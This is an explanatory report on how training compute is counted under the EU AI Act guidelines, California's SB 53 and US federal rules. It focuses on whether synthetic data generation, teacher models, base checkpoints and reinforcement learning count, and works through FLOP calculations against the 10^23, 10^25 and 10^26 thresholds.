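# Whether synthetic data generation, teacher models and base checkpoints count toward training compute

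## Training compute and the work that precedes the final run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP (plural FLOP), or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or operations per second, instead measures how fast a chip works. The European Union and California place extra legal duties on developers once a model's training compute passes a threshold, as the US federal government did for a time.

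In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for basing thresholds on training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They wanted the threshold to serve as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, not to determine how dangerous they are. They noted that there was no standard method of counting compute, but did not think the exact details were critical because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year.

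The definition of training compute matters more now because developers spend their compute differently. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the long first stage of training took 90 to 99% of the total, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay Epoch AI produced with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Since then, developers have come to rely heavily on text generated by other models and on larger models that smaller ones learn to imitate. This work is called upstream compute because it happens before or outside the final run, the last large training stage that produces the released model's weights. Whether it counts toward the model's total depends on the definition used.

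### What it costs to run a model and to train it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. The computer splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its own grid of parameters and passes the result to the next layer. The final layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

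The cost of a forward pass follows from that multiplication. If a layer receives the numbers x₁, x₂, … and holds the grid of parameters W, then each number in its output is a sum of products:

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + …

Each parameter appears in exactly one product, and the computer adds that product to a running sum. So each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, for every token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, which means that a forward pass over D tokens through a dense model with P parameters takes about

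C ≈ 2 × P × D.

Reading a prompt costs this much, and so does generating text, because the model needs one forward pass for each new token.

Training adds a backward pass. The computer compares the predicted probabilities with the token that really came next, which gives a measure of error, and then works back from the last layer to the first. At each layer it calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It also calculates how the error would change with each number in the layer's input, since the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. Both calculations take one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. The backward pass therefore costs about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and training as a whole costs about

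C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The parameter update itself takes very little compute per token, because it happens once per batch and each batch contains many tokens.

The European Commission's non-binding guidance on the AI Act, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the training formula and cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues. Both formulas are approximations. They leave out operations whose number grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, which are a small part of the total for a large model unless that text is very long. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should be the number used per token.

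One of the Commission's own examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it took

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

If somebody then used the same model to generate a trillion tokens, that would take

2 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about a tenth as much. For a sense of scale, Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The training run above would keep one such chip busy for nearly 400 weeks. In practice it would take longer, since chips never run at full speed throughout; the Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

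### One model from start to release

To illustrate where the upstream operations come in, suppose a developer wants to release a dense 8-billion-parameter model that is good at mathematics. The developer already has last year's model of the same size and shape, and a larger one with 70 billion parameters.

The developer pre-trained last year's model by starting with random weights and training them to predict the next token across 15 trillion tokens of text. A model picks up most of its general ability during pre-training. The developer saved the finished weights, and the new model starts from them instead of from random ones. Saved weights used this way are called a base checkpoint.

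The web has a limited number of worked mathematics problems, so the developer has the 70-billion-parameter model generate a trillion tokens of them as synthetic data. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter of the larger model, while training on it once takes 6 FLOP per parameter of the smaller one. Generating a token therefore takes more compute than training on it once whenever the generating model is more than three times the size of the model in training. In practice, the total compute used for generation depends on how much of the training text is synthetic. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI puts generation at about 25% of the pre-training compute and describes the model as a relatively extreme case.

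The final run then uses distillation to train on those trillion synthetic tokens and another trillion tokens of ordinary text. In distillation, a larger teacher model supplies its probabilities for every candidate next token, and the smaller student model learns to match them. This gives the student much more to learn from at each position than ordinary training, which shows it only the token that came next. The teacher needs a forward pass over the ordinary text to produce those probabilities. It already calculated them for the synthetic half while generating the text, so the developer only has to save them. Someone also had to train the teacher. Meta made its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models in roughly this way, by distilling them from a larger one called Behemoth.

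Distillation and synthetic data overlap. A student model trained on text its teacher generated is also imitating the teacher, and many developers call that distillation even when the student isn't trained on the teacher's output probabilities.

Post-training, the last stage, includes fine-tuning on selected examples and, increasingly, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a checker or a separate reward model scores them, and training updates the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating and scoring the attempts does not change the weights. For simplicity, the invented model's post-training consists only of reinforcement learning, on 200 billion tokens of its own attempts.

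| Step | Effect on the new model's weights | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training last year's 8-billion model on 15 trillion tokens | Sets their starting values | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Training the 70-billion teacher on 15 trillion tokens | None | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating 1 trillion synthetic tokens | None | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Computing teacher probabilities for 1 trillion ordinary tokens | None | 1.4 × 10^23 |
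| Final run on 2 trillion tokens | Updates them | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| Generating 200 billion tokens of attempts in post-training | None | 3.2 × 10^21 |
| Training on those attempts | Updates them | 9.6 × 10^21 |

Direct training compute is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters. On the narrowest reading, it includes only the final run and the training on attempts, about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. All the rows total 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 70 times as much, and most of that is the teacher's training.

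The base checkpoint is hard to classify. Its 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP updated parameters that the new model inherits, but whether those were the new model's own parameters depends on whether last year's release and this year's count as one model or two. The attempts generated in post-training are also hard to classify, though less so, because generating them changes no weights but the updates could not happen without them.

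Post-training adds little to the invented total, as was typical when Heim and Koessler wrote. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, with about 14% as the highest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, and recommended counting pre-training alone. That part of their argument is now outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pre-training the underlying model. During that stage, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam for US school students, rose from 10% to 71%. Counting only pre-training would leave out the compute that produced this gain.

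### The thresholds

The figures 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations recur in the rules. One A100 running at full speed would need about ten years to perform 10^23 operations, a thousand years for 10^25 and ten thousand years for 10^26.

- Above 10^23 FLOP in the EU, a model that can generate language, or make images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though some open-source models escape the documentation duty.
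- Above 10^25 FLOP in the EU, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.
- Above 10^26 operations in California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, under the act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
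- Above 10^26 operations under the US federal rules, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 obliged developers to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would make those reports quarterly.

The federal entry is mostly of historical interest, since Epoch AI describes the order as defunct. The European thresholds are in force. A July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gives 10^23 as the indicative figure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

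The thresholds do not all apply to the same total. California and the federal rules count "integer or floating-point operations", but including integer operations makes little difference while floating-point arithmetic dominates training. The totals differ more between the EU's two thresholds. The Commission compares direct training compute with the lower threshold and cumulative training compute, a wider total, with the higher one.

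The invented model stays under 10^25 FLOP however one counts. But if its teacher had 140 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and were trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, training the teacher alone would take 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting all upstream compute would then put the small model over the EU's higher threshold, even though its final run would use the same number of operations as before.

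### Shares of a common cost

If the developer distils five models from the same teacher, adding the whole 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to each model's total would count the same operations five times. Dividing the compute equally, one form of amortisation, would assign about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to each model. The same choice arises when several models train on one synthetic dataset or start from one base checkpoint.

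Any counting rule for these cases fits one equation. Let U₁, U₂ and so on stand for the compute of each upstream step, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the share of each that falls to the model in question:

total = direct training compute + s₁U₁ + s₂U₂ + …

Calculating a model's training compute requires deciding, for each upstream step, whether the step's compute is part of the total and, if several models share the step, how much to assign to each. The model's share is 0 if the rule leaves the step out, 1 if it counts the step in full, and 1/n if it divides the step equally among n models.

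## The European rule and its general test

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the provider of a model that has them must meet the systemic-risk duties. The article does not list what the cumulative amount includes.

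The Act's recitals are numbered explanations that precede its articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, cumulative compute includes the compute for any activity before deployment that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. So the EU's legislators decided that at least some upstream compute counts. They did not mention teacher models, base checkpoints or reward models, but they did not present their list of examples as complete.

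### Two totals with the same name

The European Commission tried to fill the gap with Annex A.1 of its July 2025 guidelines, where paragraph 115 defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it means compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", or direct training compute. For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative amount. The Commission also prescribes the cumulative amount for assessing whether a model has systemic risk. Otherwise the definition would be circular, since a provider would need to know whether its model has systemic risk before choosing which total to use in deciding that.

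A provider therefore compares direct training compute with 10^23 FLOP and cumulative training compute with 10^25.

The same synthetic data can count in one comparison but not the other. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model from random weights on 2 trillion tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model generated half of those tokens, and the developer never published them.

Training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

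Generation: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Training used slightly less than 10^23 FLOP. Generating the data took more compute than training, but it is not counted in this comparison, so the model does not meet the criterion. In another example, a different developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, 3 trillion of which are unpublished text generated by a 400-billion-parameter model.

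Training: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Generation: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The cumulative total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the synthetic data has put the model over the higher threshold.

The first developer may still have duties, because the 10^23 FLOP figure is only indicative. The Commission would treat a model below it as general-purpose if, exceptionally, the model could competently perform a wide range of tasks. It would not treat a model that can only transcribe speech as general-purpose, even if the model was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

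The Commission does not explain why it chose the narrower total for the lower threshold, but it shows how it arrived at 10^23. It estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Each estimate covers only the training run, not data generation. A provider that included upstream compute in its own total would therefore be comparing it with a threshold based on estimates that exclude it. The Commission also wanted a criterion that was simple to check, since many companies have to work out whether they provide a general-purpose model.

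### What counts as contributing

The Commission decided that a complete list of what counts toward the cumulative total was not feasible because development methods vary and change quickly. Its general rule, in paragraph 116, is that providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Compute that directly updates the model's parameters always counts.

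The test in the guidelines differs slightly from the one in the recital, which depends on what the developer intended. Under the guidelines, compute counts only if it has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ when a developer generates a dataset to improve a model, finds it useless and deletes it. The developer intended to enhance the model's capabilities, but the Commission excludes the compute because it contributed nothing.

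The recital also covers only compute used before deployment, while the Commission treats a provider's further training of a released model as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects the provider to keep monitoring total training compute. One can reconcile the two by treating each update as training that comes before the updated version is deployed, although the Commission does not say this explicitly.

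Under the general rule, the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning appears to count toward the cumulative total, because the model improves by learning from those attempts. It is less clear whether this compute also counts toward the direct total. That depends on whether producing the material for an update counts as "directly contributing" to it.

In paragraph 119, the Commission gives examples of compute that providers need not count, including compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train parent models used in distillation. The other examples are less specific to upstream compute.

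**Evaluations and red-teaming.** The Commission exempts "purely diagnostic processes" because they measure a model without improving it. If a developer takes the prompts that broke the model in red-teaming, has another model write better answers and trains on them, generating those answers is not purely diagnostic, because it contributed to the finished model. The guidelines do not cover the harder case of a developer who saves twenty versions of the weights during training, evaluates them all and releases the best. Those evaluations change no weights, but they determine which version is released.

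The Commission also exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". It gives the example of exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique. Such research informs the developer but doesn't supply data or weights to the new model. Without this exemption, a provider might have to trace every past experiment behind its current methods.

The exemption is awkward to apply to automated research. Developers can have a program train hundreds of small models with different settings, such as the size of each parameter update, and pass the best settings straight to the large run. No human needs to learn anything from the search. Read literally, the exemption would not apply and the search would count, but the exemption's purpose probably would cover it, since only a few settings reach the large run. The same difficulty arises if an AI agent designs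 the experiments and writes the resulting training code.

**Reward models and value functions.** A value function resembles a reward model, but it estimates partway through an attempt how well the attempt will turn out. Both help the released model learn, so a strict contribution test would count the compute used to train them. The Commission exempts this compute without giving a reason. The most likely reason is that it updates the parameters of a different model, as does the compute used to train a parent model for distillation.

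Only the training of these auxiliary models is exempt. Running a reward model to score attempts is not on the list, so it seems to count under the general rule. The Commission adds that the exemption holds "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". When a model grades its own attempts, this seems to conflict with the rule that compute used to update the model's own parameters always counts. The Commission probably means that the provider counts the model's training only once, even if the model also served as the grader.

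**Recomputation of activations.** During the forward pass, a chip normally stores the numbers each layer produces, called activations, because the backward pass needs them. A large model can produce more activations than fit in the chip's memory, so developers store some and have the chip recalculate the others during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them amounts to an extra forward pass, which raises training compute from about 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 8 without changing the finished model.

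For a run that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, the chips might therefore execute about 1.07 × 10^25. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models and only one would exceed the threshold, because its chips had less memory.

### Discarded data and failed experiments

Compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the cumulative total even if the developer later filters that data out. But the Commission exempts "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded", although no model trains on the data in either case.

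The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer had to generate all of them to select the 10. If the developer had rejected the whole batch and dropped the method, none would count. Many real cases fall between these two.

Suppose a developer tries ten ways of prompting a 70-billion-parameter model to write mathematics problems, and generates 100 billion tokens with each. Each batch takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer trains a small test model on each batch, finds that one prompt works much better than the others, keeps that batch and deletes the other nine. One could describe the same work as selecting the best tenth of a dataset, in which case all 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP used for generation counts, or as nine failed experiments and one success, in which case only 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP counts.

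The Commission's reasoning at first seems to favour the smaller figure, but the argument for that figure also undermines the Commission's own example. The argument is that the tenth batch would contain the same text if the other nine had never existed, and that the developer gained knowledge about prompts from those nine. But each of the 10 selected samples would also read the same without the other 90. The developer needed the 90 only as a comparison for picking the best 10, and the nine deleted batches served the same purpose.

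A more workable approach is to look at what the developer was choosing between. If a filter scores individual samples and keeps the best from all ten batches, that is a single selection and all ten count. If the developer abandons a method after learning that it doesn't work, that is an experiment. But a developer who abandons nine prompts and keeps the best 1% of their output has not discarded the results, so all nine batches would probably count, adding about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for a small amount of text.

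### How the April draft differed

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had consulted on a narrower rule in April 2025. Under its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, compute counted only if the activity that used it was part of training the model or fed directly into that training.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
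| General rule | Training, and activities feeding directly into it | All compute that contributes to capabilities |
| Research before the large pre-training run | Does not count | Does not count if it helps only through lessons learnt by humans |
| Accuracy | Approximations may change the result by less than 5% | Estimate may be off by up to 30% |
| Estimate due before the large pre-training run | Pre-training compute | Cumulative training compute |
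| Lower threshold | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

The change in the general rule matters most for techniques that neither text mentions. The draft counted a new technique only if it fed directly into training, whereas the final guidelines count it if it contributes to the model's capabilities, unless it resembles one of the exemptions. For example, the AI Office had expressly excluded "hyperparameter tuning" (the automated search for training settings) and smaller test runs from the total, but neither is on the final list of exemptions.

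The final rule does not always give a larger total than the draft, though. In the draft, the AI Office gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of training that counts. Developers using that method usually train a reward model on people's judgements of the model's answers, so the draft arguably counted a step that the Commission now exempts. The final rule, which is wider, might also have counted the training of teacher models if the Commission had not exempted it. Under the draft, a provider could have argued that training a teacher contributes only indirectly to training the student.

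The AI Office had also excluded methods that improve a model while it is in use, such as scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps). The Commission dropped the sentence that excluded them, but they probably still don't count, because Article 51(2) covers only computation used for training.

The Commission raised the lower threshold tenfold because it considered several of the models behind the draft figure unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. These models came from academic groups or non-profits and were used only for research.

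### Estimating the total

Providers may estimate training compute from the model's architecture, using the formula 6 × P × D, or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP/s (H) and the share of that speed they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

One of the models in the guidelines generates images and took 200,000 chip-hours to train. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, which gives

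(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

For a model with the same description, the AI Office had assumed 56% utilisation, a figure from another model's documentation, and got 1.2 × 10^23. A provider should know its own utilisation more accurately, but it would still have to check whether the figure includes recomputed activations, which the guidelines exclude. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also covers both methods. It describes the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

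The guidelines allow any method if the provider's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If a provider reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure should therefore lie between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, so the model might be over the threshold even though the provider reported a smaller number in good faith. The whole range is under the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24.

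An estimate can omit an entire upstream step and still fall within the 30% margin. Epoch AI estimated that generating synthetic data for phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. At the same ratio, a larger model that took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train would need about 2.3 × 10^24 more for generation, for a total of 1.13 × 10^25. A provider that left generation out would report 9.0 × 10^24, which is within 30% of the true total but below the threshold.

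The Commission introduced the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. Using the margin to knowingly omit a required step would be a misuse, because the provider would not be giving its best judgement. A regulator could not detect the omission from the size of the error and would have to find it in the provider's documentation. The Commission expects providers to record their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

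### Notifying the Commission

Providers should make the estimate before the large pre-training run. The Commission relies on recital 112, in which legislators reasoned that developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week limit for notifying the Commission starts. If it is under, the provider should track actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold.

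Suppose a provider plans to spend 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating unpublished synthetic data and 1.0 × 10^24 on post-training. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the two weeks start when the provider makes the estimate, before pre-training begins. Under the April draft, the advance estimate would have covered only the 8.0 × 10^24 for pre-training. The AI Office reasoned that pre-training still made up the vast majority of training compute and that providers might not know the rest that early.

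The notification should state the estimate to two significant figures and describe the estimation method. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Passing the threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest by arguing, for example with benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will also consider how far the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a disputed upstream step could matter even for a model that is over the threshold without it. A model below the threshold is not necessarily exempt, because the Commission can designate it if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

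### Legal force and changes in 2026

The guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and it could disagree with the guidelines about which compute counts. A provider might argue that Article 51(2) covers less than the Commission's general rule does. The Court could also decide that some of the compute the guidelines exempt should count, since neither the article nor recital 111 contains the exemptions. For now, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that follows them has little reason to expect the Commission to require it to count more compute.

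The European Commission plans to revise its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and experience require. In May 2026 the guidelines' download page still listed only the July 2025 publication.

The EU amended the Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published on 24 July, to take effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It did not change this part of the rule. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the 10^25 threshold, the phrase "cumulative amount of computation" and the two-week limit.

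The Commission can make some binding changes itself through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. Article 51(3) requires it to adjust the systemic-risk threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 53(5) also allows it to set methods of measurement and calculation for the technical documentation, which must cover computing resources and energy use. A delegated act under Article 53(5) would give providers a binding method for documenting compute, although that provision does not mention the systemic-risk threshold.

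CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises answers from the AI Office, which had been relying mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office expected those discussions to intensify after August 2026, and the Commission to use its formal enforcement powers only where they proved insufficient.

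## California's SB 53 and the US federal reporting rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has one sentence on what counts as training compute, while the European Commission wrote an annex to explain it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

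SB 53 applies to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers train on a broad data set. A foundation model is also a frontier model if its developer trained it using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the definition reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, that total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to a "preceding foundation model". The definitions do not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

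SB 53 covers computing *for* a stage of training, so it is wider than the EU's direct training compute. In reinforcement learning, generating and scoring attempts changes no weights, but a developer in California should count both steps because they are computing for reinforcement learning. The same reasoning probably covers a teacher model that runs alongside the student during the final run and supplies its probabilities, because the teacher's forward passes are part of that run even though the teacher was trained earlier.

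The European Commission exempts recomputed activations, but SB 53's definition has no list of exemptions, so it is unclear whether they count in California. A developer could argue that they should not, since the extra operations add nothing to what the model learns, but the chips did perform them during the training run.

### Whether the list is complete

Suppose a developer trains a dense 500-billion-parameter model from random weights on 28 trillion tokens. Five trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text generated by the developer's unreleased model, which has 2 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

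Final run: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.8 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 operations

Generation: 2 × (2 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.0 × 10^25 operations

Training the larger model: 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations

The final run alone is below California's threshold. Adding synthetic data generation brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the threshold, and adding the larger model's training brings it to 3.44 × 10^26.

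On a narrow reading of SB 53, activities not on the list do not count, so the 500-billion-parameter model is not a frontier model. The best argument for this reading is that every listed activity changes the model's own weights. Courts often interpret an open-ended phrase, such as "other material modifications", according to what the specific items listed with it have in common. The act also defines a model weight as a parameter that is "adjusted through training", which suggests that training means adjusting weights. Generating text with a different model does not adjust the new model's weights.

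The legislators also had examples to copy if they wanted a wider count. The EU had already named synthetic data generation in recital 111. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department counted it in an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). New York's legislators included a clause on distillation in their frontier AI law. These examples are weaker evidence, because California's legislators may not have considered the question.

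The broad reading relies on the words "shall include", which normally set a minimum. The drafters wrote "means" where they wanted a complete definition, as they did for "frontier model" itself, but switched to "shall include" in the next paragraph. One can also fairly say that a developer who spent 2 × 10^25 operations generating the training text trained the model "using" that computing power. Even "computing for the original training run" could refer to work done to prepare for the run.

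Supporters of the broad reading can also point to the act's purpose. In the findings reproduced by AGORA, legislators tied catastrophic risk to advances in model capabilities and called for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". If synthetic data makes a model more capable, leaving out the compute used to produce it understates the scale of the project.

That argument has no obvious limit, because teacher models, failed experiments and small test runs also contribute to capabilities. The Commission adopted a contribution test and needed a list of exemptions to keep it manageable, but SB 53 has no such list. The narrow reading therefore seems stronger for teacher training and for data that a developer generates well before the run. The broad reading is more persuasive for data generated during a listed stage, such as reinforcement learning.

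In the example, the developer is already a frontier developer because its larger model exceeds the threshold, so the choice affects only whether the smaller model needs its own transparency report. According to the National Law Review, that report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The choice could matter more to a company that has no larger model and buys the 5 trillion tokens. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold when training the model. A company that buys finished text has arguably not used the seller's computing power. So even if the broad reading made its model a frontier model, the company might not be a frontier developer.

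A compute total near the threshold matters more in California than in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below its threshold. Before passing SB 53, legislators narrowed it to exclude foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

### California's annual review

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power and instead told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new act to change the definitions. A court could still interpret the wording if a developer and the state disagreed about it.

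The California Department of Technology reprints the definition on its page about the review but does not interpret it. It invited comments on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and considered only comments it received before 1 June 2026. Its first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report as filed.

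The act sets out what the department must consider, and some of the factors favour a narrow count. The department should aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A cloud provider can see that a customer is running a very large training job, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the training data included text from another job, perhaps months earlier and at a different provider.

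The department should also prefer definitions that let developers know early whether SB 53 will cover them. This matters less for synthetic data, because a developer usually generates pre-training text before the run begins and so knows how much compute that took. The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to forecast, and SB 53 already counts it.

International standards may support a wider count, since the EU's cumulative total includes the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data. But the department has a stronger duty to align with definitions in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes.

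### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a 10^26 threshold before California did. It applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Commerce Department described these in the Federal Register as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing serious security risks. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

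The order did not define training or list what counts toward the total, so it left open whether the compute used for synthetic data, teacher models and base checkpoints counts. The argument that a developer trains a model "using" the computation that produced its data applies here too, and the order lacks even a partial list that could be used to counter it.

A broad reading could only have mattered for students above the minimum size, though. An 8-billion-parameter student is too small to meet the definition, however much computation went into its teacher.

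The order did produce some reporting. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The proposed rule and the single training run

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the one-off survey a quarterly requirement. A company would have to notify the department if it conducted "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the proposed thresholds for models and computing clusters at the time.

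The proposal defined "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Its examples included unsupervised learning during pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback during fine-tuning. A model does not learn while it writes synthetic data, so generating a dataset before training would not count. Generating attempts during reinforcement learning probably would count, because it is part of how the model learns.

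The proposal differs from SB 53 mainly in its unit of measurement. SB 53 totals compute by model, while the proposal compares each training run with the threshold. In the example above, the developer would have to report the larger model's 2.4 × 10^26-operation run, even if it never released that model, but not the smaller model's 8.4 × 10^25-operation run.

The government would therefore learn about a large teacher directly, without adding the teacher's training compute to each student's total. It might also learn about the students, because the department's questions would have to cover a company's other work on dual-use foundation models. But a company whose runs were all below the threshold would receive no questions, even if it had bought a large amount of synthetic data.

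A harder problem is telling where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 9 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, the developer adds the two and gets 1.8 × 10^26. The federal proposal has no comparable instruction. Since it covers "any process" by which a model learns, the developer could treat each stage as a separate run and report neither.

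The department could reply that "training" and "training run" share one definition, which includes both pre-training and fine-tuning, so the whole sequence is one run. The threshold makes more sense on that reading, but the wording does not require it. It is also unclear under the proposal whether a developer that further trains last year's base checkpoint is continuing the earlier run or starting another.

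The proposal also called for companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. These reports would reveal some of the hardware used to generate synthetic data. But a developer could spread the work over smaller clusters that it would not have to report, because many copies of a model can generate text independently.

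Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out before the Commerce Department had issued a final version, so the rule never took effect.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. A company would need a licence or an exception to send a model's weights abroad if the model was trained with 10^26 or more operations. The restriction did not apply to published weights.

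The bureau counted the operations in pre-training and all later training, including fine-tuning. It gave the same formula as the Commission, 6 × P × D, and told developers to count the operations that the training steps require "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This seems to exclude recomputed activations, which would be unnecessary on a chip with more memory. The bureau also excluded collecting and curating the training data.

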